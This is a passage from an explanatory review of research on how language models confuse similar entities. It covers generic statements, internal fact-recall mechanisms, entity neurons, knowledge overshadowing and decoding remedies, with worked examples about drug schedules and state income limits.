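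Both models then ranked the three statements in the same order as people do. The order held whether the question came with a picture or just asked about "my bear", and for both animals and objects. But the models extended generic statements less readily for objects than for animals. This might make wrong transfers between products less likely, though the study didn't include product versions.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also checked whether the models were reacting only to particular words. They added reworded sentences with the same meaning, such as "every bear" for "all bears" and "a bear" for "bears", and plotted the 8-billion-parameter model's representations in two dimensions. In the middle layers, sentences with similar meanings lay close together even when worded differently. But the researchers did not alter these representations to see whether the model's answers changed, so it isn't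 clear whether the model uses the grouping.

A model can rank generic statements correctly without knowing what follows from them. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models, up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked whether it is reasonable to infer from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" that Chuck is cute, and separately whether this follows deductively, meaning with certainty. The right answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. For this simplest pattern, the models averaged 80.5% on the reasonable inference but 25% on the deductive one, so they usually treated "cats are cute" as if it covered every cat. Models that did well on one question tended to do badly on the other, which suggests that some leaned towards "yes" whatever the question.

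Asking a model to reason step by step often lowered its accuracy. Among models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy on the standard problems fell by 11 points on average, though both versions of GPT-4o improved. The researchers read a sample of the mistakes and found that some came from treating a generic as a universal rule, so that a single exception seemed to refute it. The best models still scored about 96% on the standard problems without step-by-step reasoning, and all 28 models tested are well behind current models.

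### Statements about something unrelated

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, put a true but irrelevant statement before a factual question, whereas in the experiments described above the question was about the property in the statement. In one example, the statement was that Honda makes the Honda Civic, and the question was about the original language of a film called *A Secret*. Llama 3 answered "French" without the statement and "Japanese" with it.

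Across 106 million combinations of statements and questions, adding a statement changed Llama 3's answer 38% of the time. Accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, because many of the original answers were already wrong. Of 500 examined candidate answers that had become likely only after the statement was added, 71% were the right kind of thing for the question, such as a language, but their value came from the thing in the statement.

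These errors have the same form as a wrong transfer, because the answer is of the right type but comes from the wrong entity. They also occur between unrelated entities, such as a car and a film, which share no category that would suggest a common language. So a wrong answer that matches something in the prompt may come from the prompt's influence rather than from a belief that the two things are alike.

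However, the experiment exaggerates the problem for chatbots. Cheng and colleagues used models that had not been instruction-tuned. Such models just continue a text, and may treat neighbouring sentences as connected.

### How much this says about wrong transfers

Language models show several of the effects that psychologists found in people. They extend properties within categories, give more weight to similar things and, in at least two cases, take account of the difference between "all", "some" and a generic statement. But none of these studies compares different kinds of property, which is the most important comparison for drugs and products. Misra and colleagues proposed it as a next step in 2022, and Rodriguez and colleagues also listed it among the things they had left out.

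An invented property such as "daxable" could describe a bird's bones or its feeding habits, so a careful reasoner can't tell which similarities matter, and tests with such words can't show whether a model picks the relevant ones. A question about a real drug usually makes the kind of property clear, and a model that knows dosing schedules vary between formulations could use that knowledge. Tests with made-up words might therefore overstate how freely models generalise in practice. They could also understate it, because models may be more likely to repeat a real dose than an obviously strange word.

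The test also uses everyday nouns such as robins, cars and toys, which appear so often in training text that the models have plenty of information about both things in each pair. It therefore provides little evidence about the situation where wrong transfers are most worrying, when a model has a lot of information about one sibling and almost none about the other.

The inference also differs, because whatever is true of all birds is by definition true of robins, but no such rule connects one tablet to another. When researchers have tested inferences between members of the same category, they have measured agreement with people, whose judgements are not always a good standard. An assistant that answers "I can't tell from this" would do badly on a test of human-likeness, even though that is often the best answer about an unfamiliar formulation. Han and colleagues found that a chat version of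 GPT-3.5 gave neutral or undecided replies to almost a quarter of the arguments about whole categories, which they considered a likely reason for its poorer match with people.

The causal evidence comes from four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the 2026 study of generics tested two models of similar size. GPT-4's behaviour is some evidence that larger models share the basic effects of similarity and typicality. Han and colleagues could see only GPT-4's answers, so their results don't show whether larger models store category and similarity in the same entangled way.

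A closer test would keep the invented names but use real kinds of property. Researchers could tell a model that tablets of an invented drug treat migraine and that patients take them every six hours, then ask about a slow-release capsule of the same drug. The careful answer is that the capsule should treat migraine but may need a different interval between doses. Researchers could then ask the same questions about real drugs with known answers to see whether models that fail on invented drugs also wrongly transfer more properties between real ones.

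## Where inside a model do two similar entities get mixed up?

A model that gives New York's income limit for New Mexico may have confused the two states, never learned New Mexico's limit, or learned it and still picked the wrong number. The answer looks the same in every case, so to tell the cases apart, researchers have to follow the model's computation from the name in the question to the answer.

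Each layer of a model has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones through several units called heads, which work in parallel. The MLP then processes each token separately. It has thousands of neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the token's representation and adds to that representation.

### How a model recalls a fact

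In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues disrupted the subject's name in factual prompts, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. The middle-layer MLPs at the name's tokens mattered most.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then traced the route from the name to the answer. They used two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and about 1,200 prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that the model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

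1. In the early layers, MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the representation of the last token of its name.
2. Attention copies the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to pick one attribute from the subject's representation.

To check the first step, the researchers converted the subject's representation into its 50 highest-scoring words. For Iron Man, GPT-2's words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. To check the order of the other two steps, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the name cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%. The rest of the prompt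 mattered at earlier layers than the name did.

Later work has revised parts of this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that Qwen-type models recall facts mainly in the early attention layers, not the MLPs. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the model as adding up several contributions rather than picking an attribute in a single step. Some attention heads attend to the subject and add its attributes, whether or not the question asks for them. Others attend to the relation and add many answers of the right type. The right answer usually scores highest because both groups of heads contribute to it.

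A sum like this can easily give the wrong answer when two sibling entities have different attributes. Suppose somebody asks how often to take slow-release venlafaxine. Patients take it once a day, but they take the ordinary tablets twice a day. The scores in this example are made up.

| Candidate answer | Added because of the question | Added because of the name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
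| Twice a day | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| For depression | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The model can rule out "for depression" from the question, but it needs the name to choose between the two schedules. Most of what it has learned about that name comes from text about the ordinary tablets.

Each step can therefore fail in its own way:

| Step | What goes wrong with a sibling | What researchers should then see |
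|---|---|---|
| Resolving the name | The model treats New Mexico as New York | New York's value for every attribute |
| Adding attributes | The model recognises a US state but has no income limit for this one | No wording of the question brings out the right value |
| Picking the answer | New Mexico's limit is available but another value scores higher | Some wordings bring out the right value |

### Telling names apart

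Models seem to separate well-known names in their early layers. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) used names from about 160,000 sentences to measure how closely representations of the same entity clustered and how far they lay from those of other entities. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state overlapped at the start and had separated by layer 8. Over the same layers, the clustering score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

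This measure can miss confusions between related entities. As Sakata and colleagues point out, if a model confuses Barack Obama with Michelle Obama but the data includes only one of them, the score won't reflect the confusion. They also compressed the representations with a method that looks for directions that best separate the entities, so the scores may overstate how distinct the entities are in the model.

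The researchers then tested whether a model could use this separation. They asked a larger Llama 2, for example, whether "X" referred to San Diego or San Francisco, and replaced X with the representation of one of the two cities. Across about 7,800 entities, the model chose correctly up to 74% of the time with representations from early layers, versus 50% for guessing. It was only slightly more accurate on entities with better-separated representations (a correlation of about 0.18), so the distance between two similar entities' representations is a weak guide to whether the model will tell them apart.

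In some models, a single neuron seems to identify an entity. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, gave seven models varied prompts about each of 200 well-known entities, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the last token of the name, using the score

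S = (average activation)² / (spread of the activation across prompts),

where they measured activation relative to its usual level on unrelated prompts. A neuron with an average of 10 and a spread of 2 scores 50, and one with the same average and a spread of 5 scores 20. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the winning neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

To test whether the model needs these neurons, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by a negative number. Doing this to Obama's neuron cut Qwen's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities.

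The researchers also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the average representation of an entity, and switching on one entity's neuron. They used 109 questions that Qwen could answer when it saw the real name, and counted an answer as recovered if its first token was among the model's five most likely. Switching on the right neuron recovered 63.3% of the answers, while the average representation alone and the wrong entity's neuron each recovered 1.8%. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the activation strength that worked best for each entity.

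Misspellings, acronyms and names in other scripts mostly led to the same neuron, so the neuron appears to represent the entity rather than its spelling. This gives some reason to expect related entities to have separate neurons, and New York and New Mexico do in the study's list. But Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The overlap may occur because the names in each pair end in the same word and the researchers read the neurons at the last token. Names that end in the same word don't always share a neuron, though, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones.

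Yona and colleagues didn't test whether Qwen mixes up facts about the pairs that share a neuron. If it does, products such as Tylenol Regular Strength and Tylenol Extra Strength, whose names also end alike, would be worth testing. The results might not carry over to other models, since in Llama 3.1 and Mistral only 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and 5 of those passed the switching-on test.

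### Attributes that come with the name

Once a model has identified the entity a name refers to, it seems to recall many of its attributes together. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, asked Llama models about 50 chemical elements. They trained probes to read an element's group, its column in the periodic table, from prompts that asked only for its atomic number. In the early and middle layers, these probes did as well as probes trained on prompts that asked for the group. In later layers they did much worse, which fits the idea that a model first gathers attributes and then narrows them down.

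In the same study, Lei and Cooper predicted an element's representation from its place in the periodic table and the representations of the other elements, then inserted the prediction at layer 20 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When they arranged the elements along a spiral, more than 70% of the atomic numbers the model gave were within two of the correct one. An answer that is off by one or two is another element's atomic number, so a small error in an entity's representation can be enough to produce a sibling's value.

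Some errors seem to occur because the model never retrieves the right attribute. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, examined wrong answers from three models on about 80,000 factual prompts. They checked, for each wrong answer, whether the right answer ever ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in the MLP outputs at the last token of the name. They attributed the error to the step that adds attributes if it never did, and to the step that picks the answer otherwise.

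| Model | Right answer never brought up | Right answer brought up but not picked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Patching experiments supported the distinction. They traced the first kind of error mainly to the MLPs in the lower layers and the second to attention in the upper layers.

For siblings, though, the 1% threshold is too generous, because in Llama 2 it covers 320 tokens. If a model identified a name only as that of a European country, those 320 could include most European capitals, including the right one. Yu and colleagues would then count a wrong answer as a failure to pick the right capital, although the model had no information specific to that country. The 77.9% probably includes some errors of this kind.

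### Familiar names and missing facts

Whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact depends partly on how familiar the name is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They found that some features indicated whether the model recognised a particular athlete or film. Chat models reuse these features when they refuse questions about unknown entities.

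Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) proposes that models refuse to answer by default and that features for recognised entities suppress the refusal. A familiar name can therefore switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact. New Mexico is a very familiar name, but its income limit for infants is an obscure number, so the model would answer and the number would have to come from somewhere else. The mechanism may differ between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which summarises the proposal, examined a small model in which the refusal signal consisted of features for tone, such as hedging and apology, and no feature marked invented answers.

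Partial knowledge of this kind is common. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) asked the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 about 3,669 football players, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of them, just over half, the model recalled at least one attribute and failed on at least one other. For these entities, a single signal covering the whole entity is wrong about some attributes.

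Tamoyan and colleagues trained probes to predict, before a model answers, whether it can recall a particular fact. The probes were right 82% of the time for Gemma, against a baseline of 51%. They did less well on the older Pythia models, scoring 79% on the largest against a baseline of 67%.

But the probe probably wouldn't catch many wrong transfers. The researchers labelled a fact "known" if the tokens of the right answer were mostly among the 500 most likely tokens, and "forgotten" if they were mostly among the least likely 30% of the vocabulary. If a model was asked for New Mexico's limit and ranked New York's first and New Mexico's tenth, the fact would still be labelled "known".

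*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. The researchers sorted wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject's name. They called an error "associated" if blocking attention to the name changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer. An example is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city that often appears alongside Obama in text. About 16% of Llama 3's wrong answers were associated errors.

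Associated errors followed nearly the same internal path as correct answers. Part of that similarity comes from the definition, which selects errors that depend on the name, but it also held in tests that didn't use attention. Existing detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated errors, where 0.5 is guessing, and between 0.86 and 0.93 on other errors. After training to refuse, the model declined only 33% of the questions that had produced associated errors, compared with 82% of those that had produced other errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

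If a model associates a related entity's attribute with a name, its internal processing should resemble its recall of a true fact. The Obama example is a different error, because Chicago is connected with Obama and the model only gave it the wrong role. Cheang and colleagues don't count how many of their associated errors came from a related entity.

### When the question and the entity compete

The kind of answer, such as a capital or a language, seems to be determined before the entity. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched the activation at the last token of one prompt into another prompt, "The capital of France is", at every second layer of four models. To test the relation, the first prompt asked for France's official language, so the answer "French" meant that the relation had carried over. To test the entity, it asked for the capital of Japan, so "Tokyo" meant that the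 entity had carried over. A third test put the two in conflict by asking for the language of Japan. "French" then meant that the relation had dominated, and "Japanese" that the entity had.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Entity takes effect | Entity starts to win the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 28 | Layer 6 | Layer 18 | Layer 18 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 18 |
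| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 36 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 | Layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 | Layer 24 |

"Takes effect" means that more than 40% of the patches worked at that layer and the next one tested. In the layers between the two points, the last token carries the kind of answer wanted, such as a capital, but not yet which entity the answer is about. If the information about the entity then arrives weak or blurred, the model would naturally give an answer of the right type that belongs to a different member of the category. Agarwal didn't test this prediction. Only three of the eight kinds of prompt were about facts, and the others asked for things like plurals and past tenses.

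In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer model on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 16 relations each. They prove that such a model can store a subject as the sum of all its attributes and use a small MLP to select the requested one. When they made the representations too small to hold all the attributes, 78% to 84% of the errors gave the right subject's answer to a different question. A much smaller share gave the attribute of a subject with a similar representation, the equivalent of a wrong transfer.

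That ratio is a poor guide to real models. The facts were random, so no two subjects were siblings with most attributes in common, and real siblings probably have much more similar representations. Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes could read attributes from names in five real models, but they left the comparison of errors to future work. More direct evidence from real models is limited. *HalluSAE* (2026) links two features, in layers 23 and 24 of the model it studied, to answers that replace one entity with another, but the features may only reflect a mistake that began earlier.

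### Why finding information isn't enough

In Agarwal's study, replacing the representation of "France" with that of "Japan" at the name's token changed the answer to "Tokyo" 90% to 100% of the time in the early layers, but only 2% to 4% of the time in the late layers. By the late layers, the model has already copied what it needs to the end of the prompt. A probe might still identify the country at the name's token, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe finds.

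Patching tests whether a model uses a representation, and it can also deliberately cause a wrong transfer. In Anthropic's 2025 study, researchers inserted features for California while the model processed a prompt about Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that swapping one state for another inside the model is enough to cause the error, but not that the error usually happens that way.

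Even when a patch changes a model's answer, the new answer can mislead about what the patch carried over. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced one entity with another in a question and recorded how the activations halfway through the model changed. They then added that change to the activations for a different question about the original entity. In one example they replaced SLIB, a piece of software, with JDeveloper, which Oracle makes and which is written in Java. A perfect transfer would push the answer towards "Oracle" when the question was about SLIB's developer and towards "Java" when it was about SLIB's programming language.

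Suppose instead that the developer question moves 3 units towards Oracle and the language question moves 1 unit the same way. Then (3 − 1)/2 = 1 unit is specific to each question, and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 units are a general pull towards Oracle. In small Qwen and Llama models, the transferred change had 45% and 49% less error than predicting no change. But it mostly reproduced the general pull. For Llama, it was about 11% worse than predicting no change on the question-specific part.

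If a researcher patches New York's activations into a question about New Mexico and the model answers 405%, the patch may have carried over New York's general associations rather than its income limit specifically. To check, the researcher would also need to ask about New York's other attributes.

### Where wrong transfers probably start

For an obscure entity related to a well-known one, the strongest evidence is for a mix-up at the step that adds attributes. Cheang and colleagues grouped subjects by how many people view their Wikipedia pages. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama 3's answers were errors that depended little on the name, compared with 34% in the most popular group. The model can infer little from such a name beyond the entity's category. The patching results on drug names fit this, since the ending of the name had its effect in the early layers, at the name's last token.

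When a model mixes up two well-known siblings, the step that picks the answer is a more likely source of the error. Llama 2 had often retrieved the right answer before giving a wrong one, though the 1% threshold may exaggerate how often. The models in Hu and colleagues' test had also learned the separate facts about two similar scientists but still chose the wrong one. Mistaking one name for another seems to be the least common cause, except perhaps when the names end in the same word.

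These are inferences from errors of all kinds, because none of the studies that located errors inside a model checked whether the wrong value belonged to a sibling. Researchers could test this directly with any open model that answers a question correctly in one wording but gives a sibling's value in another. They could copy activations from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer and one token at a time. If copying them at the name fixed the answer, the error arose while the model was resolving the name or adding attributes. If copying worked only at the end of the prompt, the model had the right value but didn't select it. The test needs a correct run to copy from, so it can't be used on facts the model gets wrong in every wording, which may be the usual case for obscure siblings.

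## Why does a well-known entity displace a lesser-known one?

A question about how often to take venlafaxine XL, the slow-release version, differs from one about the better-known tablets only by "XL". A model that overlooks those letters can give the tablets' schedule instead. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this kind of error "knowledge overshadowing". A frequent fact and a rarer one share most of their wording, and the model answers the question about the rarer one as if it contained only the shared words.

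OLMo was the first model tested for the effect. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When asked for male nurses, it included a soccer player. Its training text mentioned female nurses about 112,000 times and male nurses about 5,000 times. For AI scientists, the count was 431 for men and 0 for women. Such counts are crude, since the model also named Fei-Fei Li, a woman.

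### Popularity, length and model size

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned the idea into something measurable. They compare two sets of statements that share some words. Each statement also has distinguishing words, and each set has its own answer. In their example, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". The relative hallucination rate is

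R = HR / RR,

where HR is how often the model gives the popular answer to the rarer question, and RR is how often it gives that answer to the popular question, where it is right. If a model says "twice a day" for 90% of questions about ordinary venlafaxine and 45% of questions about the XL version, R is 0.5. At R = 1, the distinguishing words have no effect at all.

Two features of the training data should affect R. Relative popularity, P = m/n, is the number of popular statements divided by the number of rarer ones. Relative length is

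L = (length of the shared words + length of the distinguishing words) / length of the distinguishing words,

counted in tokens. For "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with "Kim Jong Un", the distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six words are shared. L is therefore (6 + 1)/1 = 7.

Product names do worse on this measure. For example, the prompt "The battery life of the Orion 5 Pro is", about an invented phone, differs from the same prompt about the plain Orion 5 only in the word "Pro". If each word is one token, the two prompts share eight tokens and L is 9. Adding "when recording video at full brightness" raises L to 15. If the suffix were three tokens long instead of one, L for the original prompt would be 11/3, or about 3.7.

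The law has the same form for popularity, length and model size S:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c), R(L) = β log(L/L_c), R(S) = γ log(S/S_c).

The constants α, β and γ set how steeply the rate rises, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the points where the predicted rate is zero. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount to R, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 has the same effect as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The formula must fail at the extremes, since it predicts negative rates below P_c and eventually rates above 1.

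### How well the law predicts

To fit the constants, Zhang and colleagues trained models on statements made of random tokens, at popularity ratios of 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1. The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters. They varied one factor at a time and kept P and L at 5 when not varying them.

They then fine-tuned models on made-up facts written in ordinary language, covering seven kinds of task such as dates, places and negation, and compared the observed rates with the law's predictions. The average relative error was 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the observed rate is 50%.

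That is a good result for such a simple formula, but both datasets follow the same plan, with the same controlled ratios. Zhang and colleagues say that measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge precisely is still an open problem, so nobody can yet put a reliable P for Tylenol into the formula. The logarithm also fits their own earlier fine-tuning results only roughly:

| Model and task (2024 study) | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
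|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, dates | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion, places | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, 410 million, dates | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |

The rate rises along every row. The law predicts equal increases, but GPT-J's rate rose by 12.2 points from 25:1 to 50:1 and by 23.6 points from 50:1 to 100:1.

The finding that larger models overshadow more is also contested, because *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) associate larger models with better recall of rare facts. The law's evidence on size is also hard to interpret, because the 2025 paper describes training every model from scratch, but its appendix describes fine-tuning Llama 2 on the random-token data. If the appendix is correct, the larger models were already pretrained.

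Zhang and colleagues suggest that the popular answer spreads because the model overgeneralises a pattern it has learned well. Consistent with this, the 2024 study found that stronger weight decay, a training setting that usually improves generalisation, raised the hallucination rate. Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on a model's errors about the popular facts. One of its terms is √(log(1/δ)/2m), where m is the number of popular statements and δ is the probability that the limit fails, so a hundred times as many popular statements make that term ten times smaller. The limit applies only to the popular facts, so it doesn't prove that accuracy on the rarer ones suffers.

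### A stage in training

Overshadowing may be a temporary stage in training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random-token data and measured the rate of overshadowing after each pass through the data. The rate often rose to nearly 100% early on and eventually fell to 0%.

They explain this in terms of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. When popular statements outnumber rarer ones 25 to 1, they make up 96% of the data, so at first nearly all the loss comes from them, and learning the popular answer is the quickest way to reduce it. Once the model has learned that answer, most of the remaining loss comes from the rarer statements, and training begins to correct the model's errors on them.

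Higher popularity ratios and larger models made overshadowing start sooner but also end sooner, which seems to conflict with the law. This is partly because Huang and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare facts to learn. With more data, overshadowing started earlier and lasted longer. An overshadowing rate measured at one point in training is therefore a poor predictor of the model's final rate.

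Models trained on real text may never reach the end of this stage for many facts. Huang and colleagues argue that real training text is so large and varied that models don't learn rare facts well enough. An obscure formulation may appear in only a few documents, whereas their models saw every rare statement on every pass. There is some evidence of an early stage in natural training too. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that, on questions such as which of two countries is larger, OLMo 2 was already relying on how frequent the names are before its first public checkpoint.

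Huang and colleagues also looked at the attention heads. Their prompts had four shared tokens and one distinguishing token, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each token 20%. Heads that gave the distinguishing token more than that tended to disappear as overshadowing set in and reappear as it faded. In the model they describe in detail, the right answer overtook the popular one at layer 5, where one of these heads passed information to the MLP.

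They then pruned weak connections from a 410-million-parameter model that had answered a question wrong, and the pruned version answered it correctly. So the original model already contained enough in its weights to produce the answer. But they chose how much to prune by checking which version most favoured the rarer answer to that same prompt, so the result is only weak evidence that pruning would work in general.

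### Subtracting the popular answer

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has made one of these errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that models became more confident when the entities in a question and answer often occur together, even when the answer was wrong. In the group with the strongest associations, most error-detection methods did barely better than chance.

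The remedy in the 2025 overshadowing paper, called CoDA, instead tests whether the model is using each word. It masks one token of the question at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If the predictions stay much the same, the model is probably ignoring that token. CoDA then scores each plausible answer *y* by

log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question without the token),

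and picks the highest score. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing the probabilities, as in this made-up example:

| Answer | With "XL" | Without "XL" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a day | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Once a day | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |

The model would normally output "twice a day", but CoDA picks "once a day" because "XL" made that answer five times as likely. The method can recover a fact that the model has learned but underuses. It can't help if the model doesn't associate "XL" with a different schedule.

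The gains were large on tests that set a familiar answer against the prompt. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Test | Llama 2, usual method | Llama 2, CoDA | Mistral, usual method | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with an unusual ending (MemoTrap) | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Passages with an altered answer (NQ-Swap) | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Overshadowed dates | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
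| Overshadowed random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

Even with CoDA, both models got more than half the questions wrong on three of the four tests. The method also helped less as P and L increased, when users would need it most. Simpler remedies did worse. Asking Llama 2 to reason step by step raised its proverb score by only 1.3 points, and in the 2024 study, repeating the neglected words in the prompt sometimes increased the errors.

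Dividing probabilities can favor a wrong answer. Suppose "three times a day" had a probability of 0.06 with "XL" and 0.01 without it. Its ratio would be 6, and CoDA would choose it over the correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues tested general benchmarks, Llama 2's score fell slightly on two, including from 42.7% to 41.2% on the exam-style test MMLU, and rose slightly on three. *Accept or Repair* (2026) similarly reports that related methods, which push a model to follow a supplied passage, improved answers that the passage didn't support but lowered scores on answers that were already supported.

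### Names with two meanings

Wording overlaps most when two things have the same name. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models, up to GPT-4o, on 49 names such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing that refer both to a company and to something else. Every model could describe both meanings when told which one to describe. The researchers then asked for a fact that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth, and checked whether the model had picked the right one. They also recorded which meaning each model assumed when given no clue.

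| Meaning that the question requires | Name alone ("Apple") | Name with its type ("company Apple") |
|---|---|---|
| The one the model prefers | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The other one | 74.5% | 85.1% |

The overall average was 85.3%. The preferred meaning was usually the one with more Wikipedia views. Boeing the company has nearly 1.5 times as many views as its founder, and no model gave the founder's date of birth when asked for Boeing's. Models did better with Tesla and Disney, where the person is more popular. The test used only 49 names, so each one changes a model's score by about two points, and Wikipedia views are an indirect measure of what is in a model's training data.

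Those six models are now old, but newer ones also tend to settle on one meaning. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,142 ambiguous questions with 3,649 intended meanings in total. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the user's meaning without a wrong guess or a needless question 30.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 31.8%. A model that answered each question immediately, always with the same meaning for that question, could score at most 1,142/3,649, or 31.3%. However, the questions contain no clue to the right meaning, so the models aren't ignoring one. The scores also don't show whether the models settled on the most popular meaning.

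Popularity also matters when the names differ. In an example from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered a multiple-choice question with Marguerite of Valois instead of the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, who is about a third as popular on Wikipedia. Both women married Henry IV of France. Correcting for popularity improved the accuracy of all 22 models tested on all four datasets.

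### Beyond small models and shared wording

Most of the controlled evidence comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters, but Zhang and colleagues offer a few examples from larger ones. Asked who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who co-wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The model seems to have wrongly transferred an attribute between siblings. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a prompt described the lesser-known entrepreneur Elon Ganor but the model's internal associations pointed to Elon Musk.

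Riddles provide larger tests of whether strong models ignore a small change in familiar wording. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles, and 11 models that had solved the originals almost perfectly often repeated the stock solution. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.8% on riddles that need a trick and 30.1% on versions without one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. Leading models can still answer the familiar version instead, but the gap between these two suggests that this isn't inevitable. However, riddles aren't entities, and nobody has measured P for them.

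In *FactNet* (2026), 34% of GPT-4o's wrong answers about real facts confused one entity with another, such as a related one with a similar name. The study doesn't report how often the more famous entity replaced the lesser-known one.

The law can cover siblings with different names, because the shared wording may be in the question. "The Medicaid income limit for infants in" is the same text for Indiana and Kentucky. But the law has no term for how similar two entities are, and in the random-token data no entity resembles another. If only P and L mattered, a model would be no more likely to give New Mexico the limit of New York than that of any other state as well known as New York. Rodriguez and colleagues' results with birds and bees suggest that similarity does matter.

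P also measures something narrower than fame. At 100:1 in the random-token data, a hundred different statements lead to one answer and a single statement leads to another. Most of the fine-tuning tasks work the same way. For example, five unrelated events might all take place in Dubai and one in Istanbul. This is more like a majority rule than New York's 405% limit, and it fits Doyle and Tucker's finding that models do worst on minority rules. Only the arithmetic and proverb tasks repeat a single fact in different words.

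*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a broader account, in which any part of a prompt can cause an error if the model associates it strongly enough with a wrong answer. Overshadowing is one case of this. The account also covers confusion between siblings that writers describe in different words, but it includes no formula for how often the error should occur.

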